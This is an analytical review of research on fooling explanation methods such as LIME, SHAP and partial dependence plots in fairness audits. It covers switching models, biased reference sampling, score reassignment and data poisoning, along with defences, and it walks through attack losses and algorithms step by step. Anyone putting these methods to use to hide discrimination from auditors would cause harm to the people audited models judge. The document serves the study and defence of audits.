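*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) kept LIME and SHAP but replaced their sampling with data generators that learn how features go together. Ordinary SHAP might combine the size of a large house with the price of a small one, which a detector could easily spot. A good generator gives most large houses high prices.

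This was a demanding test, because the researchers let the attacker train the detector with the same generators. The best generator built random decision trees from the data. It made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit but helped SHAP less. SHAP still mixes generated values with original ones, which can produce unrealistic rows.

The defence did not work well on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 100 features. Many are shares of a population that must add up to one, and the generators probably failed to reproduce such strict relationships. A generator based on an autoencoder made LIME easier to fool than it was without the defence. An older Shapley method called IME, which averages many sampled differences in predictions instead of fitting a linear model, was fairly robust without any generator.

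Better sampling barely changed SHAP's explanations of models that were not designed to deceive, but it changed LIME's considerably. Better sampling also requires realistic training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that the law should give inspectors access to that data.

Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes a method by Blesch and colleagues that fills in SHAP's missing features with knockoffs. These are artificial copies of the features, built so that swapping any subset of the real features for their copies leaves the overall distribution unchanged. SHAP makes this kind of swap, so with perfect knockoffs its synthetic rows would follow the same distribution as real ones, and even a retrained detector could not tell them apart. But building perfect knockoffs requires knowing the distribution of the data. The survey reports that the method was effective against the original attack,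 and lists only German Credit as a test dataset.

### Detecting the switch and combining methods

An auditor can also look for signs that the model is switching. Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses conditional anomaly detection, which measures how unusual an input is given the label the model assigned to it. On COMPAS, for example, the biased rule might label nearly all real defendants of one race as high risk. A low-risk label for a synthetic defendant of that race would then be suspicious.

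The method compares each input with its nearest neighbours. If the anomaly scores of the explanation's queries differ too much from those of real data, the auditor concludes that the model may be switching. Removing the most unusual queries and recomputing the explanation can then recover the hidden feature. In an example in Baniecki and Biecek's survey, this made the racial makeup of a community the most important feature again. The survey pairs this defence only with the original attack. A developer who knew about the defence could choose a harmless rule that disagrees with the biased one less often, but that rule would hide less.

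In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They then combined the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined method ranked race first in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which that share declined gradually.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the combination only with detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one built for the combination. Such a detector could be trained on both kinds of synthetic row. Multiplying the scores also has a weakness, because if the LIME score for race is zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score is. The paper incorrectly states that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1. They can be negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

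### Choosing SHAP's reference data

A company can also mislead SHAP without changing the model, by altering or selecting the reference data. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) altered the data with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm swaps feature values between many versions of the dataset, adds small random changes, and keeps the versions whose explanations are closest to the desired one. Baniecki and Biecek tested it on healthcare and financial data.

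The altered rows may be unrealistic. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that simple statistical tests quickly detected the genetic attack on two of their four datasets. On a third, census data on income, the attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by at most about 15%, even after running for 2.5 hours.

Their own attack uses only real rows. They imagine an auditor who already knows that a company's model favours one group. The company replies that the gap between groups comes from legitimate features. In simulated hiring for a job that requires heavy lifting, for example, 73% of men and 11% of women were hired, although the decisions depended only on height and muscle mass. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. The company cites privacy and agrees to supply only a sample of rows from each group.

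It draws the first group's sample honestly and uses it to compute φ_j, the sensitive feature's score when row j of the other group is the only reference row. The overall score is the average of these numbers, so the company can lower it by giving some rows more weight ω_j when it draws the second sample. It chooses the weights that minimise

β · Σ ω_j φ_j + λ · W.

Here β is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the original score. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance predictions would have to move to turn the original distribution into the reweighted one. A standard algorithm can find the best weights exactly.

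A small example shows how the attack can escape notice.

| Reference row | Prediction | Score for gender | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The new weights shrink gender's score from −0.2 to −0.1. Half of the predictions are still 0.6 and half are 0.8, so W is zero. The SHAP scores must still add up to the same total, so the missing −0.1 moves to other features.

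The auditor has the model's predictions for everybody but not their other features, and so can test only whether the predictions in the sample look like a random draw. Laberge and colleagues used two tests, one comparing the whole distribution and the other comparing the mean. The company runs the same tests in advance for many values of λ and keeps the strongest manipulation that the tests flag less than 10% of the time. The tests flagged honest samples about 4% to 5% of the time.

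In 46 attacks with samples of 200 rows, the sensitive feature's score fell by a median of about 90% for COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, and about 50% for the income data and Communities and Crime. Laberge and colleagues report that the tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. When they tried to hide gender, relationship and marital status together, two of the scores fell considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

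The defences against the switching model don't work against this attack, because the model is unchanged and the rows are real. Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists no defence against either attack on the reference data. The simplest remedy is for the auditor to choose the rows at random, provided the company then supplies those rows.

The way a company prepares its features can alter SHAP's results. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that grouping ages into bins, or encoding race in a particular way, can change the features' importance and hide discrimination.

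### Giving people each other's scores

*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attacker who sits between the model and the auditor, such as a reseller or someone who controls the reporting system. The attacker needs to know only each person's score and protected group. The attack, called identity re-association, leaves the list of scores unchanged but reassigns some of them to other people.

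In one version, the attacker sorts everybody from highest to lowest score and checks each neighbouring pair. If a person from one chosen group is directly above a person from the other, the attacker swaps their scores with a fixed probability. The attacker repeats this several times so that the small swaps add up. In a second version, people can move several places at once.

Khan and Khan tested the attack on a diabetes dataset with 520 patients, using 20% of them for evaluation. Originally, one gender received a positive prediction 2.4 times as often as the other. Ten rounds with a swap probability of 25% reduced this ratio to 0.99, and SHAP's score for gender was close to zero. But equal odds, a measure that compares the groups' error rates and is ideally zero, moved from 0.03 to −0.26.

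On German Credit, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions grew in five of the six settings tested. A likely reason is that the algorithm, as printed, only ever moves one group down the ranking. That group had the lower rate in the credit data but the higher rate in the diabetes data.

Unlike the other attacks, this one changes individual predictions. If people receive the swapped scores, the gap between the groups actually shrinks, although some people get a score meant for somebody else. If they receive the original scores, the auditor can compare those with the reported ones. The swaps are also random, so submitting the same group of people twice should give different answers unless the attacker reuses the random choices. Khan and Khan do not test a defence.

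### Explaining a model from its past decisions

An explanation that makes no synthetic queries gives a switching model nothing to detect. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose one that uses only a model's recorded predictions. It learns a separate function f_j for each feature, so that for any subset J of the features,

prediction ≈ F(G + Σ f_j(x_j)), summed over the features in J.

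G is a constant, and F converts the total to a probability where necessary. Training hides features at random, so the functions have to work even when most features are missing. The importance of feature j for one person is the value of f_j for that person.

Rawal and colleagues say the method is invulnerable to the attacks that undermine other explanations in audits. The claim is plausible for the switching model, because the recorded decisions about real people come from the biased rule.

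However, the method measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a model's output is x1, and a second feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. If training hides each feature half the time, the best linear fit gives x1 a weight of 0.81 and x2 a weight of 0.48, even though the model ignores x2. It would therefore be hard to use this method to settle the dispute in Laberge and colleagues' audit, where the company claims that gender only appears to matter because it is correlated with strength.

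Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that observational data cannot establish whether a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about cause and effect. They also conclude that no explanation computed after training can certify that the reasoning is fair. They cite Anders and colleagues as proving that no such method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but that theorem covers only certain gradient-based methods, and Anders and colleagues also propose a defence.

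A company that supplies the records can still influence Rule of Thumb's result by choosing which rows to hand over or reassigning the scores in them.

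## Bending a partial dependence plot by altering the data behind it

A partial dependence plot (PDP) averages a model's predictions over reference data, so a developer can change the curve by altering the data and leaving the model as it is. Dimanov and colleagues had already changed PDPs as a side effect of retraining networks to hide a sensitive feature. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, were the first to attack the plots deliberately, and they changed only the data.

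In a hypothetical attack, a developer has to give an auditor a dataset for computing the plot. The developer leaves the model unchanged and alters columns other than the plotted one, because the plotted column's own values do not affect the curve.

"Data poisoning" more often means corrupting the data used to train a model. Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists this as a separate kind of attack because it changes the model. Reference-data poisoning happens after training and changes only the explanation.

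### The attack loss

Let X be the altered reference data, X′ the original data, and Z the grid of values at which the software computes the curve. PD(X, z) is the height of the curve at z, and T(z) is the height the attacker wants there. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises

L(X) = (1/|Z|) · Σ (PD(X, z) − T(z))²,

where |Z| is the number of grid points and the sum runs over all of them. The loss is the average squared gap between the present curve and the desired one.

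A robustness check has no target. It looks for the curve furthest from the original by minimising

L(X) = −(1/|Z|) · Σ (PD(X, z) − PD(X′, z))².

Because of the minus sign, lowering this loss moves the curve away from where it started.

The two formulas adapt Dombrowski and colleagues' loss for images. They omit the term that kept the output constant, which is unnecessary when the model is unchanged. Neither formula penalises changes to the data, so an attacker who minimises either one has no reason to keep the altered rows realistic. Baniecki and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for large changes as a future improvement.

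### Why the curve is centred first

By default, the software subtracts each curve's average height from all of its points before comparing two curves. Otherwise the search can make progress by shifting the whole curve up or down, which barely changes what a viewer concludes from it.

For the model f = x1 + x2, the PDP for x1 at x1 = z is z plus the mean of x2, so adding 10 to every x2 raises the curve by 10 but leaves its slope at 1. After centring, the curve does not depend on x2. The same is true of any model that adds up separate effects, so an attacker can bend a centred curve only if the plotted feature interacts with other features.

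Baniecki and colleagues tested centring on a neural network with three layers of 32 neurons. The robustness check mainly shifted the curves up or down without centring, but changed their shape with it. The researchers saw the same difference in most of the other models they tried.

### The gradient with respect to the data

To use gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each number in the dataset. Let X_ij be the value of feature j in row i, where j is not the plotted feature. Differentiating the square in the targeted loss gives

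∂L/∂X_ij = (2/|Z|) · Σ (PD(X, z) − T(z)) · ∂PD(X, z)/∂X_ij.

The target T(z) drops out of the last factor because it does not depend on the data. PD(X, z) is the average of N predictions, one per row, and X_ij appears only in the prediction for row i. All the other predictions have a derivative of zero, which leaves

∂L/∂X_ij = (2/(N|Z|)) · Σ (PD(X, z) − T(z)) · ∂f(row i with the plotted feature set to z)/∂X_ij.

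This is the paper's Lemma 1. A value gets a large gradient if changing it strongly affects the model's prediction for its row at grid points where the curve is still far from the target.

The robustness check replaces T(z) with the original height PD(X′, z) and negates the whole expression. With centred curves, the centred heights replace the plain ones. The paper's formula for the centred check also subtracts the model's average derivative over the grid, but this doesn't change the result because the centred gaps add up to zero.

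This attack holds the model's weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the data, whereas training does the reverse. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) instead uses constraints on partial dependence to guide training, which changes the model and therefore its predictions.

The derivation also depends on using the estimate that software computes, not the theoretical definition. In theory, partial dependence is an expected value over the distribution of the other features:

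PD(z) = E[f(z, other features)].

This expression contains no dataset, so the attacker has nothing to differentiate with respect to. The estimate, however, is an average over a particular dataset, and the attacker can alter each value in it. The attack therefore changes the estimate but not the theoretical quantity. An auditor who drew a large fresh sample from the same population would recover roughly the original curve.

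This attack needs only first derivatives, unlike the attacks on saliency maps, because a PDP averages predictions, not gradients. The attacker can therefore work directly on a ReLU network, without making a smoothed copy of it.

### One step by hand

In the earlier example, f = x1·x2 and the data has three rows, in which x2 is 1, 2 and 3. The grid for x1 consists of 0 and 1, and the attacker wants a flat curve at height zero. The curve is not centred, which keeps the arithmetic short.

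The PDP is 0 at z = 0 and 2 at z = 1, so the loss is (0² + 2²)/2 = 2. The derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x2 is x1, which is 0 at the first grid point and 1 at the second. With N = 3 and |Z| = 2, the gradient for each x2 is

(2/6) × (0 × 0 + 2 × 1) = 2/3.

A plain gradient step of size 1.5 subtracts 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 from each value. The new values are 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1, so the slope of the curve has halved and the loss has dropped to 0.5. Each further step of the same size halves the slope again.

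| Steps taken | x2 values | PD(0) | PD(1) | Loss | Gradient for each x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1/6 |
| 3 | −0.75, 0.25, 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 1/12 |

The values approach −1, 0 and 1, where the curve is flat although the model still multiplies x1 by x2. Two of these values lie outside the original range of 1 to 3. An attacker who had to stay within that range could at best set every x2 to 1, and the curve would keep half its original slope.

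The example also shows how centring helps a targeted attack. Suppose the attacker wants a flat curve at height 1 instead of 0. PD(0) is always 0 in this model, so the uncentred search ends at heights of 0 and 1, where the loss is 0.5 and half the slope remains. If the attacker centres both the curve and the target, the target's height no longer matters, and the search can flatten the curve completely.

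### Searching with and without gradients

Baniecki and colleagues' gradient-based algorithm first adds random noise to the data. It then repeatedly computes the gradient by automatic differentiation and updates the data with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each value separately. To hold a column fixed, the software sets that column's gradient to zero.

The default learning rate is 0.01. Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so its first step moves every value by about 0.01, however large the gradient is. In the example, ignoring the initial noise, the x2 values would become 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99, and the loss would fall only from 2 to 1.98. Adam takes many more steps here than the plain update, but it works better when some features have much larger gradients than others.

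This algorithm doesn't work on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. For these, Baniecki and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which only needs to run the model. It maintains a population of whole datasets:

1. Copy the original dataset many times and add noise to each copy.
2. Combine pairs of datasets by taking some columns from one and the rest from the other, and add the results to the population.
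3. Add random noise to every dataset, in proportion to each column's standard deviation.
4. Compute the PDP and the attack loss for each dataset.
5. Cut the population back to its original size, favouring datasets with a low loss and always keeping the best few. Then return to step 2.

They considered exchanging rows instead of columns in step 2 but thought it might change the datasets too drastically. The attacker can have the software keep each column within its original range by replacing any value outside it. The gradient-based algorithm, as printed, has no such option.

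In the algorithm as printed, the best loss can get worse from one round to the next, because step 3 adds noise to every dataset, including the best few that were kept. Leaving those few unchanged would prevent this.

The genetic algorithm is slower because it has to compute a PDP for every candidate dataset. It also finds good changes by chance, while the gradient-based algorithm computes a useful direction in which to change each value in the table, all at once. But the genetic algorithm works with any model and with other explanations that depend on reference data, including SHAP.

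Laberge and colleagues' statistical tests often detected the SHAP version of the attack. They attribute this to random changes that ignore how features are related and a loss that does not require the altered data to resemble the original. The second weakness clearly applies to the PDP attack as well.

### The Friedman and heart-disease experiments

Baniecki and colleagues used two datasets. The first is artificial and follows a formula based on Friedman's work:

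y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5.

The inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the data include extra columns that have no effect on y. The attacks targeted the PDP for x1. In the formula, x1 interacts only with x2, so if a model had learned the formula exactly, only changes to x2 could bend the curve.

The second dataset comes from real heart patients and has five continuous features, eight categorical ones and a yes-or-no outcome. Here the attacks targeted the PDP for age. Baniecki and colleagues held the categorical columns fixed, so they could alter only the four continuous columns other than age.

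They ran the gradient-based attack 30 times on each of several neural networks. On both datasets, the targeted attacks could change whether a curve rose or fell. The robustness checks also bent the curves, although separate runs could end in very different shapes. Larger networks were generally easier to manipulate.

To compare types of model, they ran the robustness check six times on each with the genetic algorithm. The table gives the average squared change in the curve, plus or minus one standard deviation. They multiplied the scores by 1,000 for the Friedman data and 1,000,000 for the heart data, so the two columns are not comparable.

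| Model | Friedman | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 3 |
| Random forest | 152 ± 76 | 20 ± 5 |
| Gradient boosting | 127 ± 71 | 77 ± 28 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 164 ± 61 | 133 ± 21 |
| Neural network | 269 ± 189 | 501 ± 52 |
| Decision tree | 332 ± 172 | 798 ± 192 |
| Support vector machine | 576 ± 580 | 451 ± 25 |

The linear model scores zero on the Friedman data, as expected, because a linear model has no interactions. Its small score on the heart data probably comes from the classifier converting its weighted sum into a probability. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 95% to 98%. An attacker can therefore flatten the curve for age somewhat by giving the patients extreme values of other features.

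Baniecki and colleagues found that neural networks, support vector machines and deep decision trees were the most vulnerable, and described random forests as apparently robust. That description fits the heart data, but on the Friedman data the forest's curve moved slightly more than the boosted model's.

These scores represent small changes. The highest heart score, 798, is an average squared change of 0.000798, or a typical change of about 3 percentage points in the predicted probability. That may be enough to reverse the trend in a nearly flat curve but not in a steep one.

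The searches also probably stopped well short of the worst case. If a model had learned the Friedman formula exactly, its curve for x1 would rise by 6.4 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 and be at about the same height at x1 = 1. Setting every x2 to 1, within the original range, would make the curve rise by 10 and then fall back to its starting height. If the models were trained on the formula's raw values, this change would score about 8,200 in the table's units, compared with the table's highest average of 576. A low score may therefore mean only that the search made little progress, and the linear model is the only one that algebra shows to be safe.

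### Model complexity as a risk factor

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that the PDPs of complex models are more vulnerable. Their first test of this again used the genetic algorithm and varied the number of trees in two kinds of model.

| Number of trees | Boosting, Friedman | Forest, Friedman | Boosting, heart | Forest, heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 ± 12 | 233 ± 22 | 1 ± 0 | 62 ± 7 |
| 20 | 114 ± 20 | 219 ± 25 | 3 ± 1 | 55 ± 3 |
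| 40 | 157 ± 37 | 219 ± 9 | 29 ± 4 | 29 ± 9 |
| 80 | 176 ± 20 | 201 ± 23 | 70 ± 24 | 21 ± 6 |
| 160 | 189 ± 8 | 216 ± 13 | 152 ± 56 | 14 ± 5 |
| 320 | 210 ± 9 | 209 ± 15 | 321 ± 95 | 13 ± 2 |

The conclusion holds for boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the model fits finer detail, but not for random forests, which average trees grown separately. Adding trees to a random forest made little difference on the Friedman data and made the curves for the heart data harder to bend.

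Baniecki and colleagues explain this by the bias-variance trade-off. A model with high variance would change a lot if trained on a different sample, and they suggest that models too simple for the task can be as uncertain as models that fit too closely. For the forests, a simpler explanation is that averaging more trees smooths out each tree's quirks. Both the boosting and forest results suggest that an auditor should worry less about a model's size than about how much irregular detail it has learned.

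They also varied the size of ReLU networks and added columns of random noise before training. Each score below comes from 30 gradient-based robustness checks. A 3×32 network has three layers of 32 neurons.

| Network | Friedman | Friedman with 8 noise features | Heart | Heart with 8 noise features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×8 | 25 ± 3 | 71 ± 9 | 11 ± 0 | 16 ± 0 |
| 2×8 | 33 ± 0 | 47 ± 3 | 8 ± 1 | 28 ± 18 |
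| 3×8 | 75 ± 24 | 89 ± 15 | 10 ± 0 | 43 ± 20 |
| 2×32 | 100 ± 32 | 204 ± 25 | 32 ± 3 | 125 ± 49 |
| 3×32 | 98 ± 42 | 176 ± 25 | 41 ± 5 | 227 ± 28 |
| 1×128 | 54 ± 15 | 39 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 | 25 ± 8 |
| 3×128 | 97 ± 50 | 156 ± 34 | 134 ± 14 | 311 ± 283 |

Deeper and wider networks usually had higher scores, but the 1×128 network was an exception. With 13 inputs it has 1,921 weights and biases, more than the 1,537 in the 2×32 network, yet its heart curve moved far less. Depth seems to matter more than the number of weights, perhaps because extra layers help a network learn interactions. On the Friedman data, the scores stopped rising at the 2×32 network.

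Adding noise features raised the score in every case except the 1×128 network on the Friedman data. On the heart data, eight noise features raised the 3×32 network's score from 41 to 227. The increase may come from false interactions the network learns between age and the noise, from the attacker having more columns to alter (12 instead of 4), or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but either would make models with dozens of features riskier to explain with PDPs.

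### Making age and sex look more or less important

The paper's two most practical examples use a support vector machine that predicts heart attacks. Its code repository, MI2DataLab's *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, runs both with the genetic algorithm.

In the first example, Baniecki and colleagues produced two altered datasets for the same model by changing only two columns, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate. The PDP rises with age on one dataset and falls on the other.

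The second example is about fairness. Suppose an auditor wants to check that the model doesn't rely on a patient's sex. The developer can hide this reliance by altering three columns of the data so that the plotted probability is about 0.5 for both sexes. Somebody who wants to discredit the model can instead alter the data to raise the plotted probability to about 0.7, which makes the model look unfair.

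Baniecki and colleagues show how little the data changed by reporting the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance, averaged over the variables, was 0.027 for the rising age curve and 0.021 for the falling one. For sex, it was 0.026 when the developer hid the effect and 0.023 when the attacker exaggerated it.

These averages may understate the changes. If they cover all 13 features, most of which did not change, the two altered columns in the rising age example have an average distance of about 0.18. For two bell curves of the same width, a distance of 0.027 corresponds to a shift of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while 0.18 corresponds to 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which an auditor with the original data could easily detect.

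The measure also compares each column separately, so it does not detect changes in how values are paired across columns. Suppose f = x1·x2·x3 and the data has three rows, in which x2 and x3 both take the values −1, 0 and 1 in that order. The slope of the PDP for x1 is the mean of x2·x3, which is 2/3. If the attacker reverses the order of the x3 column, the slope becomes −2/3. The curve falls instead of rising, although each column contains the same numbers as before and every Jensen–Shannon distance is zero.

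Baniecki and colleagues point out that the same search can help an honest analyst. If altering blood pressure and heart rate bends the curve for age, the model probably combines those features with age, an interaction the original PDP does not show.

### Limits and later tests

The attack assumes that the auditor cannot see the original data. Baniecki and colleagues think this is plausible in healthcare or in the review of a scientific paper. They did not test whether an auditor could detect the changes to the data. In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek still listed the PDP attack among those that no published defence clearly addressed.

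The datasets were small. Baniecki and colleagues tried larger ones but left them out, partly because they thought readers might see including them as exaggerating the results. They note that analysts often compute PDPs from only 100 to 1,000 rows. More rows would offer little protection against somebody who can alter all of them. In the hand example, lowering every x2 by 1 lowers the slope by 1 whether there are three rows or a million. More rows do help if the attacker can change only a few, because each row has less influence on the average.

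Holding categorical features fixed is a more serious limitation, since many datasets used in fairness audits consist mainly of such features. Baniecki and colleagues left out the Adult income data and COMPAS for this reason. The gradient-based algorithm does not apply directly to categories because they cannot be changed by small amounts. The researchers suggest that the genetic algorithm could change category codes by whole numbers, but they did not report results for this.

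Later research on PDP attacks is limited. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that very few studies attack explanations of a model's overall behaviour on tabular data, even though insurers and credit-scoring companies increasingly use such explanations.

The closest thing to a replication is *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, by Baniecki and colleagues, a team that included two of the original researchers. They used a version of the genetic algorithm on neural networks trained on three datasets: diabetes records of 768 patients, 9,871 credit records, and 5,000 artificial rows. They altered only the two most important features other than the plotted one, ran the algorithm for 200 rounds with a population of 100 datasets, and repeated each attack five times.

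The attacks could drastically change the PDP for the diabetes model in most cases. They often could not change the PDP much for the artificial data, although that network had 20 features and was the most accurate of the three, at 92%. The number of features therefore does not determine the risk on its own. The test also differed from the original one, because the goal was to push the curve's height at a single grid point towards 0 or 1. A successful attack of this kind might only shift the curve up or down, which centring would have ruled out.

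## How random starting points affect the result

The random noise that a gradient-based attack on a PDP adds at the start can determine which way the curve bends. The random weights a network starts training with can also change its explanations, even without an attack.

### Why a robustness check needs noise

In a robustness check, every term in the gradient of the loss contains the factor PD(X, z) − PD(X′, z), the gap between the current curve and the original one. Before the search changes anything, X equals X′, so every gap is zero and so is the gradient. Centring the curves doesn't change this, and neither does the Adam optimiser, which only rescales the gradient.

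The original data are the worst possible point for this search because the loss there is zero, its maximum. The loss is flat at that point but decreases in every direction away from it, and the noise moves the search off the maximum.

In the earlier example, f = x1·x2, the grid is {0, 1}, and x2 takes the values 1, 2 and 3. Let m be the mean of x2 and m0 its original value, 2. The centred curve has heights −m/2 and m/2, so the robustness-check loss is

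L = −(m − m0)²/4.

With three rows, the gradient for each x2 value is −(m − m0)/6. If the noise slightly raises or lowers m, gradient descent moves it further in the same direction. With a step size of 6, each step doubles the distance between m and m0.

| Mean of x2 after the noise | PDP slope after 4 steps | PDP slope after 8 steps | Loss after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 2.16 | 4.56 | −1.64 |
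| 2 (no noise) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.99 | 1.84 | −0.56 | −1.64 |

One search makes the curve steeper and the other flips it upside down, but both have the same loss. The noise can be even smaller with Adam, because the size of its first step barely depends on the size of the gradient.

A targeted attack doesn't have this problem. If the target is a flat curve, the centred loss is m²/4 and the gradient for each x2 value is m/6, which is far from zero at the start. With the same step size, the search reaches a flat curve in one step from either 2.01 or 1.99. The altered datasets still differ slightly, because many sets of x2 values have a mean of zero.

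### Two opposite outcomes

This matches what Baniecki and colleagues observed in neural networks. Their searches seemed to settle on two contrary curves when they had no target, but the final loss had almost no variance between runs when they did.

The argument extends beyond the three-row example. For a small change δ to the data, the curve changes by roughly Jδ, where J holds the derivative of each height on the curve with respect to each value in the data. The loss is then proportional to −‖Jδ‖², which is the same for δ and −δ. Near the start, any change that bends the curve therefore has an opposite that bends it the other way and lowers the loss equally.

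The bends that are easiest to produce also grow fastest under gradient descent. If two bends start out equal and one grows by 25% per step and the other by 10%, the first is about 13 times larger after 20 steps. Most runs should therefore end with the easiest bend or its opposite. If several bends are about equally easy, which one dominates also depends on the noise, so the runs scatter. This is only a guide to real networks, since Adam rescales the steps and the approximation fails once the data have changed a lot.

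The genetic algorithm also depends on chance, but it has no gradient to get stuck on.

### What a single run can miss

In the neural-network tests, scores varied most for the network with three layers of 128 neurons on the heart data with eight noise features, at 311 ± 283 over 30 runs. The figures would be almost the same if half the runs had scored 28 and the other half 594.

A run that scored 28 would make this network's curve look hard to manipulate, and the network look much safer than the one with three layers of 32 neurons, which scored 227 ± 28 on the same data.

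The average is also the wrong number for somebody who wants to know the worst case. For any set of scores,

variance ≤ (highest − average) × (average − lowest).

No score can be below zero, so at least one of the 30 runs must have scored about 560 or more. A score of 560 corresponds to a typical change of 2.4 percentage points in the predicted probability, compared with 1.8 points for the average score.

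Runs with similar scores can still produce different effects. The two searches in the table above have equal losses but opposite effects, so an analyst needs to look at the curves as well as the scores. Baniecki and colleagues advise repeating the check for this reason. If two outcomes are equally likely, six runs will all produce the same one only 3% of the time. But if one outcome occurs in just 10% of runs, six runs will miss it 53% of the time, and 30 runs will miss it 4% of the time.

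These repeated runs attack the same trained network, so their spread doesn't show how much the results would change if the developer trained the network again.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it usually determines the initial weights and the order in which the network sees the data.

A linear model shows how a seed can affect an explanation. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and the correct output is their shared value. The model w1·x1 + w2·x2 is then perfect whenever w1 + w2 = 1. Both weights always have the same gradient, so training changes them equally and preserves their difference. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 finish at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.4 finish at 0.2 and 0.8.

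The two models agree on all real data, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The slope of the PDP for x1 is 0.7 in one model and 0.2 in the other. Weight decay would remove this particular difference by pulling the two weights together.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a general argument in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If one seed produces a model that relies more on feature A than feature B, and another seed produces a model that does the reverse, a ranking that is accurate for each model has to change with the seed. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong for one of the models or report a tie.

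In one experiment, researchers trained 20 neural networks from different random starting points on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, then ranked the features by average SHAP score. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between networks. On average, a pair changed order in 28% of comparisons, whereas random ordering would give 50%. To check whether SHAP's own random sampling was responsible, the researchers explained a single network 20 times with different reference rows. On average, a pair then changed order in only 2% to 3% of comparisons.

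Different seeds also gave the networks different training and test rows, so the 87% probably overstates the effect of random starting points alone. When Caraker and colleagues kept those rows the same for a boosted-tree model, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. They do not report the same control for neural networks. Correlation alone was not enough to make a pair unstable, since two features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed order only 2% of the time.

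Results in other studies range from almost no agreement to almost complete agreement. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 116 graph neural networks to predict a car's actions from a description of the scene, and kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. They measured agreement between the networks' feature rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings. The average W was 0.07, compared with about 0.03 for 32 random rankings. A W of 0.07 is equivalent to an average correlation of 0.04 between two networks' rankings.

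Agreement rose to 0.14 when Spieker and colleagues counted only correct predictions, but this may not be a real improvement, because fewer networks are correct in any given scene and chance agreement rises as the number of rankings falls. They were also reassured by a kappa score of 0.6 to 0.9 for the models' agreement on the most important features. Their formula appears to assume that a feature has a 50% chance of counting as important. If so, networks that each picked one of the 45 features at random would score 0.91, and networks that each picked five at random would score 0.60.

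*Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings were stable across random seeds on elite football data. The average correlation between seeds was 0.91 for a neural network and 0.99 for a random forest.

The seed's effect probably depends on the amount of data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select important features from measurements of heat-stressed corals. When only the seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random choices would. They overlapped more when the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed, so the initial weights influenced the selection more than the training samples did.

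*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of retraining the model and rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally had the larger effect on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP had the larger effect on two with about 45,000. With a transformer on one of the larger datasets, two runs of SHAP ranked different features first for the same person 43% of the time. Caraker and colleagues found much less sampling noise, probably because their dataset was small and they averaged the scores over many people.

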